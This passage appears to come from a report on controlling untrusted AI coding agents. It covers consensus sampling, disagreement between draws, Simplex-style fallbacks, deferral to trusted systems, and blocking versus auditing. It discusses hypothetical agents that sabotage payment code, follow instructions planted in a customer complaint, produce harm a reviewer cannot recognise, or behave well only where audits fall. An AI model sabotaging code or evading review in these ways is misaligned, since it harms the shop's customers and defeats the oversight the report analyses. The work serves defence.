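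The method assumes that more than half of the models are safe. It also needs a value for s, which a company wouldn't know, so the experiments set it to the smallest possible majority.

In those experiments, ordinary consensus sampling abstained 72% of the time, returned an answer from a safe model 20% of the time, and returned one from an unsafe model about 8% of the time. Reliable Consensus Sampling never abstained, and returned an answer from a safe model 83% of the time and from an unsafe model 17% of the time. Counting only the cases where each algorithm gave an answer, Reliable Consensus Sampling's answers were more likely to come from a safe model (83% against about 72%), but unsafe models supplied the answer about twice as often overall. A shop that can wait a day for its refund repair might reasonably prefer the algorithm that abstains. The evidence is artificial, since the experimenters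 simulated the unsafe models and counted every answer from a safe model as safe, regardless of its content.

The safety guarantee is also weaker. It adds a second risk, equal to the chance that every round fails multiplied by the chance that the fallback then returns something unsafe. The chance that every round fails is the same as the abstention rate of ordinary consensus sampling, which was between 72% and 83% in the paper's own tests. The paper nevertheless treats the second risk as negligible, which it would be if the rounds almost never all failed.

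The payment example shows how the fallback can go wrong. With three models and one believed unsafe, a finalist's score is the highest probability any model gave it. The deletion would score 0.80 and the sound repairs 0.60 and 0.59, so the deletion would win whenever it was a finalist.

### Disagreement as evidence

Incrimination means producing evidence against an action, either from the agent's own statements (covered in a later section) or from its other answers. If nine of ten new repairs fix the refunds and keep the account check, the reviewer knows the fix didn't require deleting the check. The reviewer can learn this without revealing the suspicion, because the model receives only the original request.

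How much a conflict with the other draws should count depends on how often harmless actions also conflict with them. Suppose 60% of harmful flagged actions conflict with most of the other draws, but only 20% of harmless ones do. A conflict then raises the probability of harm from 15.4% to 35%. Agreement lowers it to 8.3%, still well above the 2% at which the reviewer in the earlier example could allow the action.

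The idea of comparing draws comes partly from research on detecting invented facts. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) reasoned in *SelfCheckGPT* that a model's repeated answers will agree on facts it has learned but tend to contradict each other on invented ones. They had GPT-3 write 238 encyclopedia-style passages, then drew 20 more versions of each and checked whether these supported the sentences in the original passage. The method needed no outside source of facts, and it found false sentences better than methods that used the model's token probabilities.

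Comparing wording can exaggerate disagreement, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, drew ten answers to each question and put two answers in the same group if each implied the other. They then calculated the entropy of the groups, a measure of how spread out the answers are:

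SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

Here P(c) is the probability of an answer with meaning c, and the sum is over all meanings. If all ten answers have the same meaning, the entropy is zero. In a simplified version that only counts answers, the entropy is about 0.33 when the answers split nine to one and 0.69 when they split five to five.

Researchers often score such methods by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy based on exact wording.

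Longer texts were harder to compare. When Farquhar and colleagues applied the method to biographies, one draw might describe a person's family and the next their profession, so they split each biography into separate claims and compared the model's answers to questions about each claim. A code reviewer has a similar problem, since two repairs can differ on most of their forty lines and still treat the account check the same way. It makes more sense to compare how each repair treats the check than to compare the whole text.

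More recent results are less encouraging. In 2026, Huang and colleagues found that semantic entropy scored 0.78 on base models but only 0.51, barely better than guessing, on the instruction-trained versions. The models were fairly small and answered only factual questions. The models behind the earlier score of 0.79 had also received this kind of training, so it doesn't always ruin the method. But the 2026 result means a company should test the method on the agent it uses.

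An agent's earlier steps can also make its later draws agree. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found that in a run of false claims, semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on the later claims than on the first, even though there were nearly four times as many later claims. If the coding agent wrote in its notes that the account check was obsolete, draws that start after that note may all delete the check. The reviewer would learn more from draws that start from the programmer's request.

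### Unusual answers and consistent ones

An unusual answer can be the best one. If the agent found a second account check that the other draws missed, its deletion would stand out because the agent was better informed. For 98.4% of the questions in the test on Colombian law, at least one model gave the correct answer. A majority vote of 15 models was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The vote discarded correct answers that only a few models gave. Kalai and colleagues accept this kind of loss because the only model with a brilliant answer could also be the malicious one.

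Harmless differences between answers can also look like disagreement. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about when a television service began. Some draws gave the full date and others only the year, so the method wrongly classified the model as uncertain.

When draws agree, the model may be repeating the same error. *HACK* (2025) examined errors that models made despite having the knowledge to answer correctly, and found high certainty in 9% to 43% of them. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) studied medical questions on which AI systems reached a consensus over several rounds. The final level of agreement barely separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.512), while a measure of how the agreement had formed did better (0.696). Counter-evidence overturned 14% to 26.5% of wrong conclusions but only 3.3% to 5.5% of correct ones. A reviewer might therefore learn more by testing an agreed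 answer than by drawing more answers that agree.

Agreement is even weaker evidence when the agent's intentions are in doubt. Farquhar and colleagues say their method doesn't address models that learned dangerous behaviour in training or that systematically mislead users. An agent with a fixed aim could delete the account check in every draw. A well-meaning agent could do the same if someone had planted an instruction in the customer's complaint, because the model would read the complaint each time.

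Changing the prompt may help with planted instructions. The shop could leave out the complaint and describe the refund problem in its own words. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that models repeated themselves and one another even on open-ended requests, sometimes word for word even when the prompt was paraphrased. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that much of this similarity comes from answering the same prompt, and they found that suitable prompting reliably produced more varied answers. Variety can show whether the deletion depends on one part of the request, but it won't remove a harmful aim.

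### The price of more draws

Methods that compare several draws work but require substantial extra computation, according to *When Answers Stray from Questions* (2026). A company can limit this by resampling only flagged actions. For example, if 585 of 10,000 actions were flagged, ten extra draws for each flagged action would add 5,850 answers, while ten for every action would add 100,000. A person or an automated system also has to compare the answers. Consensus sampling needs only one new answer per round, but every model must calculate a probability for it.

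Answers drawn for comparison can be generated at the same time, so they need not take much longer than a single answer. Replacing answers until one passes is slower, because the reviewer has to judge each one before asking for the next. Either way, the agent must wait before acting, because drawing another answer can't reverse a refund already sent to the wrong account.

A replacement from the same model at the same settings should be about as good as the model's usual work. Trying to make the draws more varied can lower their quality. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) notes that repeated sampling and more aggressive settings bring instability as well as cost. If every new repair also deletes the account check, the shop has paid for several repairs and still needs someone else to write a usable one.

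## Handing the step to a trusted system

Aircraft engineers have faced a similar problem for decades, because they may want to fly with a controller (the part of a system that chooses each movement) that performs better than any they can prove safe. Rules for commercial aviation treat a dangerous failure as negligible only if it happens less than about once in a billion flight hours, and nobody can test a neural network for that long. Run-time assurance lets such a controller fly while a simpler system stands ready to override it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a filter that changes the controller's commands only when they would endanger the aircraft.

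### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture, a widely used design, dates from the 1990s. Its primary controller normally runs the machine and does not have to be proven safe. Its backup controller is simple enough for engineers to verify, although it may perform less well, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) notes. A monitor tracks the machine's state and the primary controller's proposed commands, and a switching rule determines which controller runs the machine.

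*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. The instructor has to keep the car out of trouble but doesn't have to complete the learner's route. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) also stresses that the backup doesn't have to do everything the primary controller does. A parcel drone's backup might only be able to land. The hard part is deciding when to switch, because the instructor has to brake early enough to prevent a crash but not so early that the learner never gets to drive.

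Hobbs and colleagues explain the timing with a car heading for a wall. The constraint set contains every state that breaks no safety rule at that moment, so the car is in it as long as it hasn't hit the wall. The safe set is smaller, containing only the states from which the car can keep obeying the rule, given its brakes. A car two feet from the wall at 100 miles an hour is still in the constraint set but has already left the safe set.

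The distance a car needs to stop is v²/(2a), where v is its speed and a is how quickly the brakes can slow it. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 8 metres per second every second, needs 400/16 = 25 metres. If it is 24 metres from a wall, the backup can no longer stop it in time, even though the car has not yet broken any rule. If the monitor checks only every half second, the car can travel another 10 metres between checks, so the backup has to take over at least 35 metres from the wall.

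To apply this rule, the monitor needs the car's position and speed and the next command, but not the primary controller's reasons for that command. The stopping distance is the same whether the controller misclassified the wall as a shadow or someone tampered with the controller. This also means engineers don't have to repeat the safety proof whenever they change the primary controller, which helps if the controller is an AI model that its developer often updates. Hobbs and colleagues still advise against using run-time assurance as a substitute for having any confidence in the primary controller.

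In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, Slagel, White and colleagues at NASA used proof-checking software to establish what a Simplex system must satisfy. The system must start in a safe state. It must stay safe while the primary controller is in charge and the monitor checks on time. Whenever the monitor's condition fails, the system must be in a state the backup can handle. From any such state, the backup must be able to run for as long as necessary without breaking the safety rule.

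The proof uses no information about how the primary controller makes decisions, but it does need limits on what the controller can do. In an example with one drone following another, Slagel and colleagues assumed that neither could exceed a stated top speed. While working through the proof, they found that they also had to cap the time between the monitor's checks. Without a speed limit, the controller could cause a collision between any two checks.

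### The F-16 that recovered itself

On a training flight over Arizona in May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, flying nearby, radioed him three times to recover. During the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which F-16s had carried for less than two years, rolled the wings level and pulled up. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

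Auto GCAS took over without an explanation of the dive from the pilot, who could not have given one. The system projects the path the aircraft would follow if it began its recovery manoeuvre, and takes over when that path would come within a safety margin of the terrain. The pilot was the primary controller, so the system also overrode a person whose intentions nobody doubted.

Auto GCAS's designers ranked preventing collisions third among its requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. The system stays inactive during landings and refuelling in the air, and when equipment it depends on has failed. The pilot can interrupt a recovery or turn the system off. Hobbs and colleagues say that this ranking was critical to getting the system accepted. During its development, one pilot said that a single needless recovery would probably lead pilots to turn it off and lose its protection.

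To define "needless", researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers measured how much time each pilot had left before it would have been too late to clear the ground, and used the results to set a limit of 1.5 seconds. A recovery that starts with less time than that left counts as nuisance-free, because an alert pilot would already have acted.

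Other Simplex systems can also wait until late to switch to the backup. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) reports that in simulations of a small local power network, the backup took over only shortly before a violation became unavoidable.

The right balance depends on how much harm an interruption does. Hobbs and colleagues contrast Auto GCAS with a lift, whose doors should reopen at the slightest sign of an obstruction because passengers can nearly always take the stairs. Discarding forty lines of unapproved code is more like reopening a lift door, while taking over a live payment system on a busy afternoon is closer to taking the controls of an aircraft. Pilots can switch Auto GCAS off because its designers trust them to know when it is wrong, so a company should not give an untrusted agent the same switch.

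### Returning control to the primary controller

In the original Simplex design, a primary controller that proposed an unsafe command stayed disabled until a person re-enabled it. This is cautious, but after one bad command the operator can lose all the work the better-performing primary controller would have done. If the system instead hands control back as soon as the danger passes, the two controllers may switch back and forth every moment or so.

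*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) gives two tests for when a backup can safely return control to a primary controller that is a neural network. In the first, the monitor simulates the network's behaviour for a set number of steps and returns control only if the network would not trigger another takeover in that time. In the second, the monitor returns control only if the machine is far enough from the point at which the backup would take over. Neither test can make the system unsafe, because the monitor keeps checking every command after the return.

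They used the distance test on a simulated rover that had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. With their settings, a rover at top speed hands control to the backup if its next move would bring it within 0.41 metres of an obstacle. The backup returns control only once the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. The gap between the two distances prevents rapid switching.

While the backup drove, the network kept proposing commands. The rover did not carry them out, but the researchers simulated their results and used them to train the network, with a large penalty for unsafe commands. The backup had to take over in 456 of 10,000 runs. The researchers then tested the network from 1,000 starting points without a backup. Before this extra training, it proposed an unsafe command in 100 tests and reached the target in 865. Afterward, those numbers were 8 and 970.

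Penalizing the network for unsafe commands worked better than only correcting them. In a separate experiment on balancing a pendulum, Phan and colleagues replaced each unsafe command with a safe one and trained the network on the replacement. That network made unsafe proposals in all 1,000 test runs, while a network penalized for its own unsafe commands made none.

This result is encouraging for controllers that make mistakes, but a company should be careful about applying it to an untrusted agent. The rover's monitor checks for every collision it is meant to prevent, so a network can avoid the penalty only by driving safely. A code reviewer, however, misses some harmful changes, so penalising an agent for every flagged change could teach it to write harmless code, or to write harmful code that the reviewer doesn't recognise.

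### Checking a backup that nobody has verified

Ordinary Simplex needs a backup that engineers have proved safe, which can be difficult to build for a complicated machine. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove this requirement by checking each plan as the machine runs. At every step:

1. The primary controller proposes its next command.
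2. The backup controller builds a plan that starts with this command and ends in a state the machine can safely maintain, such as standing still or flying in a circle.
3. The monitor simulates the plan. If the machine's behaviour is uncertain, the monitor calculates all the states it could reach.
4. If the whole plan is safe, the monitor stores it and lets the machine carry out the proposed command. Otherwise, it rejects the plan and has the machine carry out the next command from the last plan that passed.

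The machine therefore always has a safe plan to fall back on. If the backup controller produces a dangerous plan, or the simulation takes too long, the machine continues with the stored one. Mehmood and colleagues prove that the machine stays safe as long as it begins with a safe plan and the monitor never accepts an unsafe one, whatever either controller does. A monitor could meet this standard by rejecting every plan, so they prove separately that the primary controller keeps control throughout if its commands always leave a way to recover safely and the backup and monitor always recognise it.

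They tested the design on simulated F-16s flying towards the centre of a circle, using imperfect neural networks to avoid collisions. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them come within 175 feet of each other. The black-box design kept them at least 1,602 feet apart, above the required 1,500. With four aircraft, both methods were safe, but the black-box design let the aircraft pass 1,600 feet apart instead of 5,342, so they stayed closer to their intended routes. The design also worked with 15 aircraft, which circled the centre although nobody had programmed them to.

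These results show that a monitor can get safe behaviour from two controllers that are both sometimes wrong. But the monitor had an accurate model of an F-16 and a safe initial plan, in which every aircraft flew in circles.

### When handing over is worth the cost

Often a reviewer can only estimate the probability that an action will lead to harm. In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out the best rule for a pattern-recognition system with a reject option, which lets it decline to classify an input. If a right answer carries no penalty, the system should decline whenever the probability of error is greater than the penalty for declining divided by the penalty for an error.

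In the payment case, suppose that a miss causes a loss of 100, as before, and that handing a step to the trusted system causes a loss of 1 from the delay and lower-quality work. Allowing an action that has probability p of being harmful causes an average loss of 100p. This exceeds 1 when p is above 1%, so the reviewer should hand over any action with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. With the earlier error rates, a flagged action has a 15.4% chance of being harmful, well above the threshold.

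Chow's rule treats the cost of declining as fixed. Learning to defer, a more recent approach in machine learning, lets that cost depend on the case and on who takes it over. A component called a rejector decides whether to use a model's answer or pass the case to an expert, which can be a person or another model. As Rayan and Tewari (2025), in *Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences*, set it out, the loss L is

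L = ℓ(y, h(x)) if the rejector keeps the model's answer

L = c(x, y, e) if it passes the case to the expert

Here x is the case, y is the right answer and h(x) is the model's answer. The first line is the loss from any error in the model's answer. The second is the loss from using expert e, which can include the expert's own errors. Developers train the rejector to minimize the average loss.

The trusted system's errors make a large difference in the payment example. If it makes an undetected harmful mistake in a share g of its steps, handing over costs 1 + 100g on average, and the threshold for handing over rises to 1% + g. The table applies this to the 585 flags from earlier. Allowing all the flagged actions would cost 9,000, and blocking them all would cost 990.

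| Trusted system's harmful mistakes (g) | Hand over if the chance of harm is above | Cost of handing over all 585 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 585 |
| 0.5% | 1.5% | 878 |
| 1% | 2% | 1,170 |
| 5% | 6% | 3,510 |

Handing over is better than blocking only if g is below about 0.7%. The trusted system can also fail openly, by producing no usable repair. The shop has then paid for the attempt and still has to block the change. Even with no hidden mistakes, handing over loses its advantage over blocking if the trusted system fails openly on more than about 41% of the harmless steps it receives. (All these figures are illustrative.)

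A trusted system has to be fairly capable as well as safe. A company can tolerate more mistakes from it if the reviewer also checks its work. The reviewer's usual error rates are more reliable for the trusted system's work than for the agent's, because a system with no harmful aim won't try to hide its mistakes.

How the rejector decides also matters. One approach hands over any case in which a language model's confidence, usually the probability it gives to its own answer, falls below a threshold. This can work for honest mistakes, but an agent that deleted the account check on purpose might give the deletion a very high probability, so a company using this measure would again be relying on the agent's own assessment.

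Rayan and Tewari instead train the rejector as a separate model, which can learn where a predictor tends to go wrong. To train it, developers need past cases with known answers. A company may have thousands of examples of ordinary coding errors but few or none of deliberate sabotage, in which case the rejector can't reliably learn to recognise sabotage.

### Handing over part of a task

Thirty-seven of the agent's forty lines may be fine, and having a weaker model redo the whole repair would discard them. Rayan and Tewari studied two ways to hand over only part of an answer. In token-level deferral, the expert can supply individual tokens, and the first model continues after each one. In one-time deferral, the rejector picks a point, and the expert writes everything from there on.

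They tested both on news summaries of up to 20 tokens, with a small language model as the predictor and a larger version of it as the expert. They scored each summary by how many words it shared with a reference summary, and combined the losses across every level of deferral, from no tokens to all of them. Token-level deferral reduced this combined loss by 7.6% compared with choosing tokens at random, about half of the 15.5% a perfect rejector could have achieved. The best method that handed over whole summaries reduced the loss by only 0.4%. One-time deferral reduced it by 2.4%, but its results varied so much between runs that this could easily be chance.

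The other test was to find a short route through 50 cities. The expert was a conventional solver that could complete a partial route but couldn't supply one city at a time, so the researchers used only one-time deferral. One-time deferral improved on random choice by 11.5%, compared with 6.2% for the best method that handed over whole routes. Both tests averaged five runs of 100 cases, and neither included a predictor trying to cause harm.

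One-time rejectors that could hand over at any point in the answer did worse than some with fewer points to choose from. For code, it may be enough to allow handovers between functions (named blocks of code) instead of at every line.

Partial deferral carries an extra risk when the agent is untrusted, because the trusted system must build on what the agent wrote. If the agent's first ten lines set the wrong refund account, a trusted model might complete the code faithfully and send the money to that account. Handing over only the three suspicious lines saves the most work if the reviewer has good reason to believe the other 37 are sound.

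Experts' time also limits how well a company can train a rejector. The usual method for training with several experts needs every expert's answer on every past case, so 10,000 cases and three experts require 30,000 answers. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that consults at most one expert per case, so it would need no more than 10,000. The method picks an expert at random for each case, and is more likely to consult that expert if the rejectors still under consideration disagree about the case.

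In their experiments on several classification tasks, this matched the accuracy of the standard method with less than 40% of the expert queries, and it saved more with more experts. The saving applies to training and does not reduce the number of cases experts must handle afterward. Part of the theory also assumes that at least one expert gets each case right. DeSalvo and colleagues suggest making this more likely by adding more varied experts, but a company may have no trusted system that can handle its hardest software tasks.

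### From aircraft to software

Auto GCAS works because engineers can predict where an aircraft will go and know a manoeuvre that will save it. Some software actions are similar. The account check that the coding agent deleted was a simple monitor, which applied a clear rule regardless of why anyone wanted the refund. If the shop moves this check to a separate system that the agent can't edit, the check will stop the wrong refunds no matter what code the agent writes. A person could then approve exceptions for customers whose cards have expired.

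No comparable rule can identify all harmful code. A hidden flaw might pass every test and do nothing for months, during which the payment system would appear safe. The shop could imitate black-box Simplex by running each change on a copy of its payment system with sample refunds, but this would reveal only the faults that the samples trigger. An F-16 model is also imperfect, but an ordinary flight controller would run into its gaps only by accident, while an agent with bad intentions could look for gaps in the shop's tests.

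The need to limit what a primary controller can do between checks carries over better. A company can restrict which files an agent can open and how much money it can move. Without a limit, even a check every minute could come too late. For example, if the payment system can send at most £500 an hour to new accounts, and a reviewer checks the refunds every hour, at most £500 can be wrongly sent before the next check.

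Software may also have no safe action to fall back on. The shop can safely set aside unapproved code, but if an agent is halfway through moving customer records between databases, stopping might leave them in a worse state than finishing. A backup may also be unable to recover money that has left the shop. Another of Phan and colleagues' simulations had a similar problem, with an artificial pancreas that controlled a patient's blood sugar. The backup could turn off the pump but could not remove insulin already in the body, so the monitor had to act before the harmful dose was given.

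Even where a safe manoeuvre exists, it usually won't finish the task. Auto GCAS can pull an aircraft out of a dive but can't fly the rest of the mission, and nobody expects it to. But a company that hands a coding step to a trusted model wants a working repair, and a model weak enough to trust may be too weak to write one. The model's safety is also less certain than a verified backup's, because the company has no proof of it and relies on the model's simplicity or track record. If someone planted an instruction in the customer's complaint, a trusted model that reads the complaint might follow the instruction as readily as the agent did. A human programmer is less likely to follow it, but takes longer and can't take over all 585 flagged steps.

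The trusted system may also lack something the agent knows. If the agent had found a second account check that made the first unnecessary, a weaker trusted model could spend hours repairing refunds around the first. Telling it where the second check is would save that work. Passing on the agent's whole explanation would be riskier, because a trusted model that found it persuasive might delete the first check again.

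## Blocking an action and auditing it afterwards

If no trusted system can write the refund repair, the reviewer must either block the agent's forty lines or let them go live and have an engineer audit them on Thursday. Blocking is safer for this one change, but over a long task the share of work it wastes can be far larger than the share of actions it blocks.

### What a block does to a long task

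When the reviewer in the earlier example blocked everything it flagged, the company lost 5% of the agent's good work. That figure applies when each action is a separate job. But agents often work through a chain of steps, each building on the last, so a single false alarm can stop the whole chain.

If a reviewer wrongly blocks each harmless step 5% of the time, independently of the other steps, and any block ends the task, a task of 20 harmless steps has a 36% chance of finishing (0.95^20).

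| Steps in the task | Tasks finished if the reviewer flags 5% of harmless steps | Tasks finished if it flags 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 95% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% |

As an illustration, suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks of 20 steps each, and a reviewer flags 5% of harmless steps. The agent would complete about 1,220 steps, about 500 of them in tasks it never finished. These figures probably overstate the damage, because false alarms tend to cluster. A reviewer that flags one line of payment code will often flag the next, so some tasks get several flags and others get none.

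If a person can release a block, most of the work that would have been lost is only delayed. A harmless task of 20 steps triggers one false alarm on average, so if someone takes two hours to review each alarm, the average task takes two hours longer. The shop could accept that delay for the refund repair. But if the agent is fixing a broken checkout page, the shop can't sell anything while it waits for the review.

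Blocking an action can also cause harm. For example, an agent may pay a refund in two steps, first marking it as paid in the shop's records and then telling the bank to send the money. If the reviewer blocks the second step, the records show a payment that the customer never received. If the agent sends the money first and the reviewer blocks the update to the records, the records still show a debt, and the shop may pay it twice.

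Database engineers avoid this by grouping steps into a transaction, which takes effect as a whole or not at all. A company can do something similar by having the agent work on a copy of its systems and then releasing all the changes together. But it can't copy an outside bank's systems or a customer's inbox. For tasks that reach outside the company, the reviewer can judge the full sequence of steps before the agent starts, much as the monitor in black-box Simplex simulates a whole plan before the machine begins it.

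The agent may still depart from the plan halfway, and the reviewer then has to compare the harm of stopping it with the harm of letting it continue. A rule against ever stopping halfway would be unwise with an untrusted agent, because the agent could start a delicate operation just so that the reviewer couldn't block what it did next.

### Whether the review can wait

Whether an audit can replace a block depends on u, the share of the damage that the shop can no longer undo when the audit finds it. With the earlier losses of 2 for blocking good work and 100 for a miss, blocking all 585 flagged actions costs 990. Letting them all run and auditing every one costs 90 × 100 × u, or 9,000u. Auditing is therefore better only if u is below 11%. If each audit itself costs 0.5, the limit falls to about 8%. (These figures are illustrative and assume that the auditor recognises every harmful action.)

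If the agent rewrites a help page badly, for example, the harm falls easily under that limit, because the shop can restore the old version and few customers will have read the new one. A refund sent to a thief's account is close to the other extreme, because the thief may empty the account within minutes. The shop also can't undo an email that reveals a customer's address, even if the recipient agrees to delete it.

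Damage also tends to become permanent over time. If another 1% of it became permanent every hour, the engineer would have about 11 hours to finish the audit, so finishing it on Thursday would be too late for a change that went live on Tuesday.

A company can sometimes make an action reversible so that it can review the action later. It can keep old versions of its code, move deleted files to a holding folder, or hold each refund to a new account for two days before the bank sends it. With the refund delay, an audit on Thursday might catch a fault introduced on Tuesday before any money left. But every honest customer with an expired card would also wait two days longer for a refund.

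The number of audits the company can carry out matters just as much. If its engineers can examine only 200 of the 585 flagged actions, letting all 585 run would leave about 59 harmful actions unaudited, for a loss of about 5,900. The company would do better to let through only as many flagged actions as it can audit in time, choosing those that are easiest to undo, and block the rest.

### Choosing what to audit

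Suppose a company picks n of its agent's N actions at random and audits them. If m of the N actions are harmful, the chance that the audits include at least one of them is about

1 − (1 − n/N)^m

Each harmful action has an n/N chance of being sampled, so the chance of missing it is 1 − n/N. Raising that to the power m gives the chance of missing all m harmful actions. The formula is approximate because it treats the misses as independent, but the error is small when few actions are harmful.

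If a company randomly audits 200 of an agent's 10,000 actions, and 10 of the 10,000 are harmful, the chance of finding at least one harmful action is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. To raise that chance to 95%, the company would have to audit about 2,600 actions, more than a quarter of the total. If 100 actions were harmful, the original 200 audits would have an 87% chance of finding at least one. Random audits are therefore much more likely to expose an agent that does harm often than one that does it rarely.

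Finding even one act of sabotage would be valuable because it would cast doubt on the model's other actions, but the auditor has to recognise it. If engineers recognised only half of the harmful actions they read, the 18% would fall to just under 10%.

A company that can audit only a few actions will find many more harmful ones if it picks from those that were flagged. In the base-rate example, 100 of 10,000 actions are harmful, so 200 random audits find two harmful actions on average. If the company instead draws the 200 from the 585 flagged actions, of which 90 are harmful, it finds about 31.

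Spending the whole budget on flagged actions would be a mistake, because the company would learn nothing about the 9,415 actions that the reviewer didn't flag. The example assumes that 10 of those are harmful. If the agent had found a kind of harm that the reviewer can't see, there might be 500, and the audits of flagged actions would give the same results. The company can find out how many harmful actions the reviewer is missing only by auditing unflagged ones, and it has to choose them at random so that the sample represents the rest.

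Even then the estimate is rough. If the company audits 100 unflagged actions and finds nothing wrong, it can be 95% confident only that there are fewer than about 280 misses. With 1,000 clean audits, the limit falls to about 27. Each week, the company could audit 100 flagged actions, which would find about 15 harmful ones, and 100 random unflagged actions, and combine the unflagged results across weeks. Over 50 similar weeks, those 5,000 random audits would find about five misses, enough for a first estimate of the rate. These figures are also illustrative. The weeks are similar only if the agent and the reviewer stay the same, so a company that replaces its model has to start counting again.

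The company should also draw the sample after the agent has acted. An agent that knew in advance which changes an engineer would read could behave well only in those.

### Hearing first or hearing later

When an audit follows a block, the reviewer may stop the work first and hear objections later. Courts in the United States have long had to decide when officials may do this. The Constitution forbids the government to take a person's property without due process of law, which usually includes some chance to be heard. It doesn't bind a private company reviewing its own software, but the judges' reasons are useful to anyone deciding whether to hear objections before or after acting.

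In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a US Supreme Court case, 20 New Yorkers challenged how officials ended welfare payments. Under the city's procedure, a caseworker discussed any doubts with the recipient, and a supervisor then sent a letter giving the reasons for ending the payments. The recipient had seven days to ask a higher official to review the decision and could submit a written statement. Recipients could appear in person and question witnesses only at a hearing held after the payments had stopped. Those who won that hearing received the payments they had missed.

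The Court held that the full hearing had to come before the payments stopped. Stopping them first might deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits", and back pay months later wouldn't feed that person in the meantime. The judges added that people who have to spend their days finding food are badly placed to challenge a welfare office's decision.

The opinion did not require a hearing before officials act in every kind of case. It lists earlier cases in which officials acted at once and heard the owner later, including seizures of food unfit to eat and of a mislabelled vitamin product. It quotes an appeals court's explanation that officials may do this when the public faces harm and the private interest is reasonably judged less important.

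Six years later, the US Supreme Court reached the opposite result for disability benefits in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge had received them since 1968, originally for chronic anxiety and back strain. In March 1972 the state agency that monitored his condition sent him a questionnaire, and he replied that he was no better. The agency obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, then wrote to him that it had tentatively decided his disability had ended, giving its reasons and offering him time to send more evidence.

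Eldridge wrote back that he had arthritis of the spine, not a strained back, and that the agency already had enough evidence to prove his disability. The agency kept to its decision, and in July the Social Security Administration told him his payments would stop at the end of the month. He could have asked the agency to reconsider and then had a full hearing, but he sued instead, arguing that the hearing should have come before the payments stopped. Two lower courts agreed, but the Supreme Court ruled against him.

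The majority said that the procedure a person is due generally depends on three factors:

1. The private interest that the official action affects.
2. The risk that the existing procedure will take that interest away by mistake, and the probable value of further safeguards.
3. The government's interest, including the money and work that further safeguards would require.

On the first, the majority noted that Eldridge would receive full retroactive payment if he eventually won, so his only interest was in uninterrupted income. The same had been true of the welfare recipients in *Goldberg*, but disability benefits didn't depend on financial need, so a disabled worker might have savings, a pension or a relative's wages to live on. The judges admitted that the hardship could still be serious, since more than a year usually passed between the last payment and a decision after a hearing.

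On the second factor, they thought a hearing would add little. Welfare decisions often depended on whether officials believed the recipient, but disability decisions were based mostly on medical reports, X-rays and test results, which a doctor can set out on paper. Before stopping payments, the agency also had to tell the worker what evidence it relied on and why, let a representative read the file, and accept a written answer. The written answer was important because it let the worker address the exact points in dispute without appearing in person.

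The third factor included both the cost of holding hearings and the cost of paying benefits until they took place. If benefits continued until the hearing, nearly everyone would ask for one, and the government would seldom recover what it had paid to people who were not entitled to it. The majority said the deserving might end up bearing these costs, because the money for social programmes is limited.

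Justice Brennan, who had written *Goldberg*, dissented. He pointed to evidence that after the payments stopped, a lender foreclosed on the Eldridges' home, their furniture was repossessed, and the couple and their children had to sleep in one bed. Retroactive payment could not undo the hardship the family had already suffered, even if it replaced the lost money.

In *A Re-evaluation of Mathews v. Eldridge in Light of Administrative Shortcomings*, Kubitschek accepted the three factors but thought the Court had applied them to mistaken assumptions. The judges had trusted officials to follow the law in good faith, yet the Social Security Administration had a policy of disregarding appeals court rulings except in the individual cases they decided. She also cited congressional studies suggesting that two disability adjudicators judging a case independently would agree only slightly more than one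 time in four. If that is right, the decisions depended on judgement far more than the majority had supposed. Congress had already passed a temporary law in 1983, which it later extended, allowing disability recipients to keep their benefits until a judge had heard them.

The three factors largely match the earlier formula for the value of a hearing, although a court has to weigh them without exact figures. Under them, blocking the forty lines of refund code is closer to Eldridge's case as the majority saw it. If the block is wrong, the shop can release the same code a day later and will have lost little except time. Meanwhile, the reviewer can state which lines worried it and accept one written answer, which an engineer can check against the code. Blocking an agent's order of medicines for a hospital ward is closer to *Goldberg*, because a patient may need the medicine before anyone has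 finished reviewing the order, and approving it later can't undo a missed dose.

In both Supreme Court cases, holding a hearing first meant that welfare payments continued while officials listened. A reviewer can instead delay the action while hearing from the agent or the programmer, so suspicious code doesn't have to run in the meantime. The main drawback is the wait, which a company can limit by promising a decision within a fixed time.

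### What appeals reveal about mistakes

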